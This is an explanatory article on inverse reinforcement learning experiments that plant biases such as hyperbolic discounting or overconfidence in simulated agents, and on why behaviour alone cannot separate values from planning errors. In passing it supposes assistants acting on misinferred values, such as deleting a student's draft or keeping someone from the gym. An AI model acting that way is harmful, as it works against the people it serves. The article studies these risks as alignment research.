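# Synthetic demonstrators with planted biases and the identifiability of values

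## What a planted-bias experiment is

A planted-bias experiment tests whether a method for inferring an agent's values from its behaviour can allow for the agent's errors. Such methods are known as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and they all need an account of how the agent's values lead to its actions. People often act in ways that serve their values poorly, because they misjudge how long work takes, give in to temptation or overlook risks. To test whether a method can allow for errors like these, researchers build a simulated agent, called the demonstrator, with values and errors they have chosen. They let it act, then compare what the method infers from its behaviour with what they put in.

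### One missed deadline, two explanations

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month in advance, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A natural explanation is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found this tendency in both academic and other tasks, but people did not underestimate how long others would take. One group of 37 psychology students expected to finish a thesis in 33.9 days on average and took 55.5.

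However, an observer who sees only which days the student worked does not know what the student expected. Those days could also fit a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

Suppose the student starts 30 days before the deadline and the paper takes 35 days. One explanation is that the student expected 14 days of work and wanted to finish 16 days early. Another is that the student expected 50 days of work and was content to finish 20 days late. Both explanations predict the same starting day, because the starting day is the desired finishing day minus the expected duration. The observer can't work out both of those from the starting day alone.

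Which account is right determines how to help the student. An assistant who knows that such papers take 35 days should tell the optimistic student to start 51 days before the deadline, and the unhurried one to start 15 days before it. Shah and colleagues add a worse possibility, that a method that models the student as a hyperbolic discounter, a person who gives disproportionate weight to immediate rewards, might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An AI system acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

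It is also unsafe to leave the error unexplained and treat it as random noise. Shah and colleagues, in the slides of a talk on the same work, *On the Feasibility of Learning Human Biases for Reward Inference*, credit Christiano (2015) with the objection that this limits the learner to human performance. A learner that does not know how the person went wrong cannot tell which parts of the behaviour to improve on.

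### The terms of the problem

Researchers usually state the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward function. It also has either a final time step or a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. For the student, a state could record the days left and the pages written, the actions could be writing and resting, and the transition rule could assign probability one half to producing two pages in an evening of writing.

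The reward function assigns a number to each state or action to represent what the demonstrator values. For example, it might give ten points for a paper handed in on time and minus one for each night of lost sleep. A policy specifies what the demonstrator does in each state, or the probability of each action. "Write every evening once 30 days remain" is a policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and they put all of the agent's rationality and bias into it. "Find the schedule that would be best if papers took two weeks" describes a planner. In the example above, the expected duration belongs to the planner and the desired finishing day to the reward function. Each account of the student therefore splits the observed policy π into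 a planner-reward pair, which consists of a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

A perfectly rational planner returns a policy with the highest expected total reward for any reward function it receives. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call a demonstrator irrational if its planner does not return such a policy for at least one of the reward functions under consideration. This definition covers both systematic errors and noise.

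The usual model of noise is Boltzmann-rational choice. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in state s chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking that action and planning well from then on. The constant β sets how rational the choices are. At β = 0 they are uniformly random, and as β grows they approach the optimum. With two actions and β = 1, the demonstrator picks the worse one about 27 per cent of the time if its expected reward is one unit lower, and about 0.7 per cent of the time if it is five units lower. Serious mistakes are rare in this model, so it poorly describes someone who makes the same serious mistake every day. Experimenters can also combine noise with systematic error. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, where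 all the agents had Boltzmann noise and some also had false beliefs or discounted the future inconsistently.

Planning derives a policy from a reward function, and IRL infers a reward function from a policy. Given the student's starting day and the assumption that the student expected 14 days of work, an IRL method would infer a wish to finish 16 days early. If the assumption is wrong, the inference will be too. A quantity is identifiable if enough data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. The student's desired finishing day is identifiable if the expected duration is given. Otherwise, only the difference between the two is identifiable, even after watching the student write a hundred more papers in the same way.

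Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone never singles out one planner-reward pair. Even when an agent's rationality is known, its behaviour leaves some of its reward function undetermined, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this holds however rich the data.

### The experiment in four steps

The experimenter first chooses a reward function. Shah and colleagues used random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Chan and colleagues used small random MDPs with ten states and two actions. Three of the states gave a reward, and each reward could take one of four values, so the true reward function was one of 64 candidates.

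Next the experimenter chooses a planner with a known error, the planted bias. One of Shah and colleagues' demonstrators is overconfident. It overestimates the probability of each move's most likely result, so it takes the shortest path to a reward even when a slip would land it among heavy penalties. The planted reward function includes those penalties in full. The demonstrator looks indifferent to them only because of its planner, but a method that assumes sound planning may well infer that this indifference is one of the demonstrator's values.

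The third step is to run the planner on the reward function and give the resulting behaviour to the learner. Some experimenters supply whole policies (Shah and colleagues supplied 8,000), and others supply samples of behaviour (Chan and colleagues supplied trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 moves). The learner typically also knows the transition rule, but it has to infer the reward function, and it starts with some assumption about the planner. The experiments differ mainly in whether the experimenter makes that assumption correct, makes it wrong, or leaves part of it for the learner to work out from the data.

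Finally, the experimenter compares the inferred reward function with the planted one. The same design can test whether a method recovers the bias. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a decision-maker biased to ignore ice, generated 100 trajectories, estimated the bias from them, and then simulated 100 new trajectories with the estimated values.

Experimenters cannot make this last comparison with human subjects. As Chan and colleagues point out, an experimenter cannot choose which irrationality a person has, and has no independent access to the person's true reward function, because the same biases may distort both what people do and what they report about their preferences. An experimenter can ask people to pursue an assigned reward in a game, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) did in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on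 Learning Rewards*, but then knows only the assigned reward, not the values people bring with them.

### Four scores and what each can miss

"Compare" can mean several things, and a method can do well on one measure while failing badly on another.

Shah and colleagues score an inferred reward function by computing the best plan for it and measuring what percentage of the maximum true reward that plan collects. A score of 100 means that acting on the inferred function loses no reward in that environment. This is a sensible goal for an assistant, but a method can score near 100 after inferring very little of the true reward function. Shah and colleagues suspect this happened in some of their grids, where a method that locates only the best square can go there, stay, and collect nearly all the reward.

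Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, show how an agent's behaviour can hide an error in its learned reward function. In their example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks A first, C second and B last. The mistake stays hidden while the agent can reach A, but if A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. They also warn that when planning is difficult, a correct reward function can score badly because the planning algorithm failed to optimise it.

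Chan and colleagues use log loss, which measures the quality of the inference, not of the plan based on it. Their learner ends with a probability for each candidate reward function, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true one. With 64 candidates and natural logarithms, the loss is 4.16 if the learner spreads its probability evenly and 0.69 if it gives the true function a probability of one half. If it gives the true function a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is 6.9, so it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the even spread. Log loss therefore shows when inference has made the learner's estimate worse, and it penalises uncertainty less than confident error.

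The score requires the true reward function to be on the list of candidates, which an experimenter can arrange but an observer of real people cannot. It also ignores how wrong the other candidates are, so probability placed on a near copy of the truth raises the loss as much as probability placed on its opposite. And if two candidates lead the demonstrator to behave identically, no amount of data will separate them, so the loss stays above zero even where the remaining doubt makes no practical difference.

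Regret returns to consequences. For a given reward function it is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy actually followed. Ghosal and colleagues rescale it so that a perfect inference scores 0 and a plan no better than random behaviour scores 1:

regret = 1 − (R_inferred − R_random) / (R_true − R_random)

The R terms here are the amounts of true reward collected by the plan based on the inferred reward function, by random behaviour, and by the best plan. Suppose the best plan collects 10, random behaviour 2, and the plan based on the inference 8. The percentage score is then 80 and the normalised regret is 0.25. Only the regret adjusts for the reward that random behaviour would collect, so a score in one experiment does not translate directly into a score in another.

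Regret also depends on a plan carried out in a particular environment, so it can hide the same mistakes as the percentage score. Gleave and colleagues describe the extreme case, where the environment moves the agent to a random state whatever the agent does, so regret is zero for every reward function.

Regret can also be low when the inferred reward values are inaccurate. Ghosal and colleagues measured both regret and the squared error of the inferred values, and found that the two usually moved together. But when the learner assumed a demonstrator noisier than the real one, the squared error rose while regret stayed about as low as with the correct noise level. They attribute this to the fact that adding a constant to a reward function can leave the eventual behaviour the same. The discrepancy may matter to a researcher who wants to know what the demonstrator values, even though it is harmless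 for an assistant working in that one grid.

Gleave and colleagues propose comparing reward functions directly, after removing differences that can never change an optimal policy. They prove that a small distance on their measure guarantees low regret even if the transition rule changes, provided the comparison gives enough weight to the transitions that the optimal policies produce.

The remaining score is accuracy in predicting actions. Shah and colleagues kept the rewards in place, moved the walls of the grid, and counted how often the inferred planner and reward function together predicted the demonstrator's next move. This is the only one of the four scores that doesn't require access to the true reward function, so only it can be applied directly to people in everyday life. It is also the weakest evidence about values. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while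 wishing to quit. A model may correctly predict that the person will smoke each day and still fail to identify what they value.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a reward function can fit behaviour perfectly without being the true one. If the reward for each action is set to the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator chooses it, the standard noisy-choice model reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. But this reward function is generally not the true one, and it can give wrong predictions once the environment changes.

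Shah and colleagues' results show the gap between predicting moves and recovering rewards. For an optimal demonstrator, the variant that best predicted new moves got 72.4 per cent of them right, but planning with its inferred rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum. Another method earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum but predicted only 25.7 per cent of the moves, partly because several moves in the grids are often equally good and the learner has to guess which one the demonstrator will make. These ties do not explain the 2.6 per cent. That variant had learned the planner and the rewards together, with nothing to keep the planner close to rational, and it had found a pair that predicted the demonstrator's moves well but gave almost no information about where the rewards were.

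## How a bias is built into a simulated agent

An experimenter plants a bias by altering the demonstrator's planner. For a rational agent, the planner is usually value iteration, which works out how much each state is worth by repeating a single step, the Bellman update:

V_new(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′) × [r + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the current estimate of the total reward the agent can still collect from state s. P(s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to the next state s′, r is the reward for that move, and γ is the discount factor. The sum runs over all possible next states. The estimates start at zero. After one update, each estimate equals the best expected immediate reward, after two, the best expected total over two moves, and so on until the estimates stop changing. The agent then takes the action that gives the maximum in each state.

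Chan and colleagues went through this formula term by term and wrote eight biased versions, each with a parameter that sets the strength of the bias.

| Bias | What changes in the update | Setting that restores rational planning |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | The maximum over actions becomes an average of their values x, with weights proportional to exp(βx) | β → ∞ |
| Illusion of control | P(s′) becomes P(s′)ⁿ, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one | n = 1 |
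| Optimism or pessimism | P(s′) becomes P(s′) × exp(ω[r + γV(s′)]), rescaled in the same way | ω = 0 |
| Prospect bias | r becomes log(1 + r) for a gain and −c × log(1 − r) for a loss | none |
| Extremal | r + γV(s′) becomes the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′) | none |
| Myopic discount | γ is smaller than the environment's own discount factor | γ at its true value |
| Myopic horizon | The agent stops after h updates | h → ∞ |
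| Hyperbolic | r + γV(s′) becomes [r + V(s′)] / [1 + kV(s′)] | k = 0, without discounting |

### Altering one term at a time

The Boltzmann formula adds noise to an agent's planning as well as to its choice of action. Suppose a state offers two actions worth 10 and 9. A rational agent values the state at 10, but a noisy agent with β = 1 values it at 9.73 because it allows for picking the worse action 27 per cent of the time. The noisy agent will therefore tend to avoid states where a mistake would lose it a lot of reward. Shah and colleagues instead computed the values first and made only the final choice random, so their noisy demonstrators plan as if they will never make a random mistake. They made a noisy version of each of their six agents, one optimal and five biased, in this way.

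Two of those five, the overconfident and the underconfident demonstrator, misjudge the transition probabilities. Chan and colleagues' illusion of control formula produces the same kind of mistake. Suppose a move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. With n = 2 the agent plans as if the move succeeds 97 per cent of the time, and with n = 0.1 as if it succeeds only 38 per cent of the time. The first agent walks along the edge of a hole, while the second takes a long way round, much as Shah and colleagues' underconfident demonstrator detours around penalties it would probably never have hit.

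Optimism also distorts probabilities, but it inflates the chance of good outcomes instead of likely ones. Given an even chance of winning 1 or nothing, an optimist with ω = 3.16, one of the settings Chan and colleagues used, puts the chance of winning at 96 per cent. If the prize rises to 2, the estimate rises to 99.8 per cent. The size of this error depends on the reward function, whereas an agent with the illusion of control misjudges the odds in the same way whatever the rewards are.

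Prospect bias changes how the agent perceives rewards. With c = 2, a gain of 10 counts as 2.4 and a loss of 5 counts as −3.6, so the agent turns down an even bet between them that would gain 2.5 on average. The logarithm also makes the agent insensitive to scale, since a gain of 100 counts for less than twice a gain of 10. Because this happens even at c = 1, no value of c makes the agent rational. Chan and colleagues note that planning with distorted rewards is the same as planning rationally for a different reward function. The agent is biased only because the experimenter has declared the undistorted rewards to be the true ones.

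The extremal agent models people who remember the most intense moment of an experience and neglect how long it lasted. At α = 1, it prefers a path with rewards of 0, 0 and 4 to one with rewards of 3, 3 and 3, because it compares the peaks (4 and 3) rather than the totals (4 and 9).

### Two kinds of short sight

The table has two entries for myopia, and they produce different agents. Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 on its next move and a reward of 10 on its sixth. With γ = 0.5, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.5⁵, or 0.31, so the agent takes the immediate one. If the later reward is 100, it is worth 3.1, and the agent waits. An agent with a horizon of h = 5 doesn't wait for any reward on the sixth move, however large, because its calculation covers only the next five moves.

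The horizon also moves with the agent. An agent with h = 6 that must choose between a reward of 1 on its sixth move and a reward of 10 on its seventh prefers the 1, because the 10 is beyond its horizon. One move later, both rewards are within the horizon and it prefers the 10. Lowering γ never causes such a reversal, because the weight of the later reward relative to the earlier one stays the same as both come closer.

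Shah and colleagues gave their myopic demonstrator a short horizon, so it heads straight for nearby rewards without taking account of the best one. A fixed horizon is probably too simple for modelling people. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. A model that could change its planning depth from one state to the next predicted 64.7 per cent of the actions in new crossing episodes and 71.8 per cent in new driving episodes. A model that kept the mix of depths fixed within an episode predicted 61.7 and 67.5 per cent, and standard IRL without a horizon cut-off predicted 54.9 and 62.9 per cent.

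These figures support a varying horizon, but they don't measure foresight directly. Plain imitation, which uses no reward function or planner, predicted the actions even better (68.9 and 79.4 per cent). Kim and colleagues' planners are also less short-sighted than Chan and colleagues', because they add up rewards over a limited number of steps and then add a learned estimate of later rewards. A strict horizon counts those later rewards as zero.

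### False beliefs about the state

All of these agents know which state they are in. Evans and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their agent has a prior p(s), a probability for each state the world might be in, and it updates the prior by Bayes' rule when it makes an observation o:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

The experimenter plants an error in the agent's prior. The agent updates that prior correctly, then chooses actions by their expected reward over the states it considers possible.

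In one of their examples, an agent may want to eat at a noodle shop without knowing that the shop is closed. Suppose the agent starts 95 per cent sure that the shop is open. On the way it sees a dark window, which is twice as likely if the shop is closed as if it is open. Its confidence falls only to about 90 per cent, so it keeps walking. The reward function still gives noodles a high value, and the wasted trip comes entirely from the prior.

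Evidence can correct a false belief of this kind, but not overconfidence. After a few more signs of closure, the agent would go elsewhere, unless its prior gave closure zero probability. The overconfident agent has the wrong transition probabilities built into its planner, so it keeps underestimating the risk of slipping no matter how often it slips.

### Hyperbolic discounting and the gym

An exponential discounter gives a reward t steps away the weight γᵗ, so each step of delay shrinks the reward's value by the same factor. A hyperbolic discounter uses the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) point out in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that with k = 1, the first step of delay halves the reward's value, while the tenth reduces what is left by only 1/11.

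This explains a familiar reversal of preference. If k = 1 per day, the agent prefers 100 dollars today to 110 dollars tomorrow, which is worth only 55 dollars now. But 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 3.44 dollars now, and 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the 110 dollars, then takes the 100 dollars when day 30 comes.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, turn this reversal into a small planning problem. An agent can buy a gym membership at a cost of 1 or go home. If it buys, it can exercise at a cost of 16 or go home. If it exercises, it then enjoys a benefit of 30. Going home is worth 0 and ends the episode. With k = 1, the weights on the three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so at the start the full plan is worth

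−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1.

That is better than going home. After buying, however, exercise is immediate and the benefit is one step away, so carrying on is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −16 + 15 = −1.

Now going home is better. The discount function doesn't determine how the agent handles this conflict, and Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent that handle it differently.

A resolute agent keeps to the preferences it had at the start. It buys the membership and then exercises, and its undiscounted rewards add up to 13.

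A naive agent chooses the plan that is best by its present preferences, takes the first step, and then plans again. It buys the membership because it expects to exercise, but then goes home instead, for a total of −1.

A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly and picks the best action given those choices. It foresees that it would buy the membership and not use it, so it goes home straight away, with a total of 0.

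An exponential discounter would never buy the membership and then go home. Each step forward in time increases the weights on all remaining rewards by the same factor, so if the later part of a plan was worth following at the start, it is still worth following one step later. Exponential discounting is the only kind with this property, a result that Skalse and Abate credit to Strotz (1955). They prove that under exponential discounting the resolute, naive and sophisticated agents are all optimal.

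A resolute agent needs to keep track of time, because it may reach the same state early in one episode and late in another, and the plan it made at the start can require different actions each time. Skalse and Abate show that in some environments no policy that depends on the state alone is resolute, whereas such a policy is always enough for naive and sophisticated agents. Moghimi and colleagues criticise Fedus and colleagues for overlooking this in the hyperbolic agent they built in 2019. The agent that Moghimi and colleagues built, whose policy depends on time, performed better both in a simple environment and on Atari video games.

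Moghimi and colleagues also show that the effect of a discount function depends on the planner's other components. In their grid, an agent that sticks to its first plan picks one of six targets at increasing distances, with payoffs of varying riskiness. Replacing exponential discounting (γ = 0.8) with hyperbolic discounting (k = 1) moves a risk-neutral agent from the second-nearest target to the nearest, but moves a moderately risk-averse agent from the third-nearest to the fifth. Hyperbolic weights fall faster at first and more slowly later, so they favour both the nearby gamble and the safe distant payoff, and the agent's attitude to risk determines which it picks. An experimenter who plants two biases together therefore can't predict the result by adding up their separate effects.

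### Writing foresight into the planner

The naive and sophisticated types come from economics. According to the lecture slides *7 Naive QH Discounting* (2024), O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) compared them with a time-consistent person, using a simpler discount function called quasi-hyperbolic. It multiplies every future reward by an extra factor β below one, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. This β is unrelated to the noise parameter. With β = 1/2 and no other discounting, the gym plan is worth 6 at the start and −1 after buying, so the naive and sophisticated agents behave as before. The slides also cover partial naivety, in which a person expects their preferences to change but underestimates how much.

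Evans and colleagues built both types with one recursive formula. The agent values action a in state s, at a delay of d steps from the present, as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1),

where U is the reward and a′ is the action the agent expects to take next. The naive agent predicts a′ with the delay set to d + 1, as if it will still see things from today's point of view. The sophisticated agent predicts a′ with the delay set to 0, because by then the next step will be the present. When either agent actually acts, the delay is 0, so only the sophisticated agent's predictions are right. In Evans and colleagues' program the difference comes down to a single argument of one function.

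Their test environment is a grid of streets with restaurants. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut shop can be tempting at close range even if a vegetarian café is better overall. The naive agent takes the shortest path to the café, comes to the doughnut shop on the way and goes in. The sophisticated agent takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Without such a route, it would either go straight to another, slightly nearer doughnut shop or, if it valued the café highly enough, walk past the temptation. Shah and colleagues' naive and sophisticated demonstrators follow the same design, and in their grids the detour is more dangerous as well as longer.

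Even the term "sophisticated" is ambiguous when an agent is noisy. Evans and colleagues' sophisticated agent foresees both its own noise and its changes of preference, while Skalse and Abate's noisy version foresees only the changes of preference. In the gym example, with the noise parameter set to 1, an agent that has bought a membership exercises 27 per cent of the time by mistake. Evans and colleagues' agent considers that chance when deciding whether to buy, and because exercising would be good by its current preferences, it buys 39 per cent of the time. Skalse and Abate's agent ignores the chance and buys 27 per cent of the time.

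When two actions are equally good for the later self, one may still be much better for the earlier self, so the same reward function can have several sophisticated policies with different values. Skalse and Abate solve this problem by having the agent choose among tied actions with equal probability.

### One name for several planners

Evans and colleagues' planner keeps track of the delay to each reward. The ordinary Bellman update doesn't, because it uses only the total value of the next state, which doesn't record how far away the rewards are. Applying a hyperbolic factor at every move doesn't solve this, as *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* shows by describing the same delay in two ways. With k = 1, a single move that lasts ten time steps leaves 1/11 of a reward's value. Ten moves of one step each leave 1/1,024, since each move halves it. The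 second agent discounts exponentially only because the experimenter divided the delay into shorter moves. The paper's solution is to average many exponential discounters. If their discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight at delay t is exactly 1/(1 + t).

Alexander and Brown (2010), in *Hyperbolically Discounted Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed the value-based update that Chan and colleagues adapted for the last row of the table. The update uses the size of the future value as a stand-in for delay. Each step back in time reduces the value, and the proportion lost gets smaller as the value shrinks, which produces a hyperbolic curve.

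But a value can also be large because the reward is large. In Chan and colleagues' version, delaying a single reward R by n moves reduces its value to R/(1 + nkR), whereas the delay-based formula reduces it to R/(1 + nk). The two agree only when R = 1. With k = 1 and a delay of one move, a reward of 30 is worth 15 to the delay-based agent and 0.97 to the value-based one. The value-based agent never values a reward delayed by n moves at more than 1/(nk), however large the reward is. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, explain that the original update prevents this with a scaling factor, which divides the future value in the denominator by the reward the agent expects from the trial. Chan and colleagues' formula omits this factor.

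With the scaling factor, the two approaches agree about single rewards but still differ about sequences. The delay-based planner discounts each reward separately and adds up the results, while in the value-based planner the discount on one reward depends on the others near it. Zarr and colleagues tested this difference on 25 people, mostly students, who chose between an immediate sum and delayed payments, often three payments of 1,000 dollars spaced one or five years apart. The delay-based model generally fitted their choices better. This is modest evidence in favour of Evans and colleagues' delay-based planner as a model of people, because the payments were hypothetical and the answers noisy.

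Chan and colleagues' agent also behaves differently in the gym. With k = 1, exercising after buying is worth (−16 + 30)/(1 + 30) = 0.45, because the update shrinks the immediate penalty along with the future benefit. Buying is worth (−1 + 0.45)/(1 + 0.45) = −0.38, so the agent goes home at the start, as the sophisticated agent does. But it would exercise if the experimenter placed it in the gym with a paid membership.

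The gym allows only four deterministic policies, and each of the four planners produces a different one from the same reward function and the same k. So specifying only "hyperbolic discounting with k = 1" does not determine what the agent will do.

| Planner | At the start | Once it has a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys | Exercises |
| Naive | Buys | Goes home |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | Would go home |
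| Value-based (Chan and colleagues) | Goes home | Would exercise |

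## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from planning errors

Just as one reward function can lead to different behaviour under different planners, one behaviour can come from many different planner-reward pairs.

More data does not remove this difficulty. In 2015 Christiano described an "easy goal inference problem" in which the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this version wide open. The table already predicts the person perfectly, so the observer can't choose between accounts of the person's values by checking which one predicts better. An assistant needs a model of the person's mistakes to outperform the person, and Christiano expected that model to be at least as hard to write as a complete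 model of human behaviour.

Christiano offered no proof that the table is insufficient, but Armstrong and Mindermann did. They too assume that the observer knows the whole policy and the environment, so more observation would add no information.

### A theorem with a one-line proof

Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
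- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π. The second part holds by definition, because a planner can produce π only if it returns π for at least one reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner-reward pair compatible with a policy if it reproduces that policy exactly. They prove in the first part of their theorem that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, so the behaviour cannot rule out any account of what the agent values. It also rules out few planners, only those that do not produce the observed policy under any reward function.

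The difficulty does not depend on the planner used in the proof, which nobody would propose as a model of a person. The gym problem allows four deterministic policies. Suppose an observer considers ten reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4¹⁰ planners, or about a million. For any reward function, exactly a quarter of these planners return the policy the observer saw. If all planners are equally likely, the observed behaviour has probability one quarter whichever reward function is true, so by Bayes' rule the observer should not change the odds on any of them.

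To learn anything, the observer must consider some planners more likely than others. Armstrong and Mindermann make the point with a formula:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over all planners. Any inference about values needs the left side, which is the probability of the behaviour given the values. The observer cannot calculate it without P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. Here the extra premise is an assumption about the planner.

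### Four readings of an unused gym membership

Suppose an observer sees an agent buy a gym membership and then go home without exercising. One explanation is that the agent is a naive discounter, which wants the later benefit of exercise but finds that the effort outweighs it once the effort is immediate. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct rival explanations for any policy π without knowing anything else about the agent.

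The simplest planner-reward pair to describe combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with an indifferent planner, p_π, which returns the policy π for every reward function. On this reading, the agent wants nothing, and it would still have bought the membership and gone home with any other reward function.

Another pair combines a greedy planner, p_g, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, with a reward function, R_π, which gives 1 to the action the policy prescribes and 0 to every other action. In the gym example, buying a membership earns 1 at the start, and going home earns 1 once the agent has a membership. The agent appears perfectly rational because it wants to do exactly what it does and gets the highest possible reward at every step.

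The sign flip turns any compatible pair into its opposite. For a planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then proceeds as p would, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If p(R) = π, then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

The pair (−p, −R) therefore fits the behaviour exactly as well as (p, R). If the observer negates both the planner and the reward of the naive discounter, buying and exercising become pleasures, fitness becomes a harm, and the agent plans as if it had the opposite tastes. Negating the greedy pair in the same way gives another degenerate pair, (−p_g, −R_π). That agent always picks the worst action, losing one unit of reward at every step when any other action would avoid the loss.

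| Reading | Planner | Reward function | Best outcome for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive discounter | Follows its present preferences, then plans again | Buying −1, exercise −16, later benefit +30 | Buying and exercising |
| Indifferent | Returns the observed policy for any reward function | 0 for everything | All outcomes are equally good |
| Greedy | Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each observed action, 0 for any other | Buying and going home |
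| Sign flip of the naive discounter | Reverses all rewards, then plans as the naive discounter | Buying +1, exercise +16, later benefit −30 | Buying and going home |

The last column assumes that an assistant adds up rewards without discounting. An assistant that accepted the first reading would help the person get to the gym. One that accepted the sign flip would sell the person a membership and then keep them from going to the gym, because an unused membership is the worst outcome under the original reward function and therefore the best under the negated one.

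Opposite reward functions can also fit the same behaviour without an absurd planner. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think Bob is bluffing, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this situation, and Alice acts rationally under either, given what she believes about Bob's cards.

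Even complete knowledge of how an agent works may not settle what it values. Armstrong's earlier essay, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then keeps pressing a second button. That is the agent's entire algorithm. If it values the first button, the switch resembles coercive brain surgery. If it values the second, the switch frees it from a constraint. The switch may also change the agent's tastes.

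### How much the ambiguity can cost

An assistant that cannot tell which reward function is true still has to act, and it might look for a policy that is safe under all of them. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on how safe such a policy can be. They studied an agent whose reward signal may be wrong in unknown ways. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to an assistant that observes behaviour distorted in unknown ways:

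max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Here π is the assistant's policy and Reg(π, R) is its regret if R is the true reward function. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function with its negation. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap between the best total M and the worst total m that any policy can collect. That gap, M − m, is the worst possible regret. If the assistant's policy collects G under R, its regret is M − G. Under −R, the best possible total is −m and the same policy collects −G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half the worst possible regret. Everitt and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1, so they pair R with 1 − R, but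 the argument is the same.

Under the naive discounter's reward function, the best total in the gym example is 13 and the worst is −1, a gap of 14. Suppose the assistant knows only that either this reward function or its negation is true. If it makes the person exercise, its regret is 0 under the reward function and 14 under the negation. If it keeps the person at home from the start, its regret is 13 or 1, respectively. It minimises its worst-case expected regret by tossing a fair coin between exercise and an unused membership. The expected total is then 6 under the discounter's reward function, and the expected regret is 7 whichever function is true.

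Everitt and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a household robot that receives full reward for standing in the shower. The designers presumably did not intend this, so the robot might bake cakes instead. But if any reward can be corrupt, the reward for baking cakes may be wrong and the reward for standing in the shower may be correct.

The bound concerns the worst case, so it does not show that an assistant would do this badly. It would not apply to an assistant with good grounds for dismissing −R, but observed behaviour cannot provide those grounds when the planner is unrestricted.

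One of the paper's reviewers for the machine learning conference NIPS (2018) saw little novelty in this part, because an unrestricted planner plays the same role as an unrestricted corruption of the reward signal, which Everitt and colleagues had already covered. The reviewer considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution.

### Why watching in more environments does not help

Some ambiguities about rewards are mild. Doubling every reward does not change an agent's preferences, so an observer does not need to detect it. An optimal agent in one environment may reveal little about places it never needs to visit, but the observer can learn more by watching it in environments with different transition rules, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, citing Amin and Singh (2016). Rawat and Rust explain that some ambiguity can remain even when the observer knows the planner.

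If the planner is unknown and unrestricted, observing the agent in more environments does not separate its values from its planning errors. The observer can treat any collection of environments as one large environment with a starting state that leads to each of them. The agent's behaviour across them is then a single policy, so Theorem 1 still applies.

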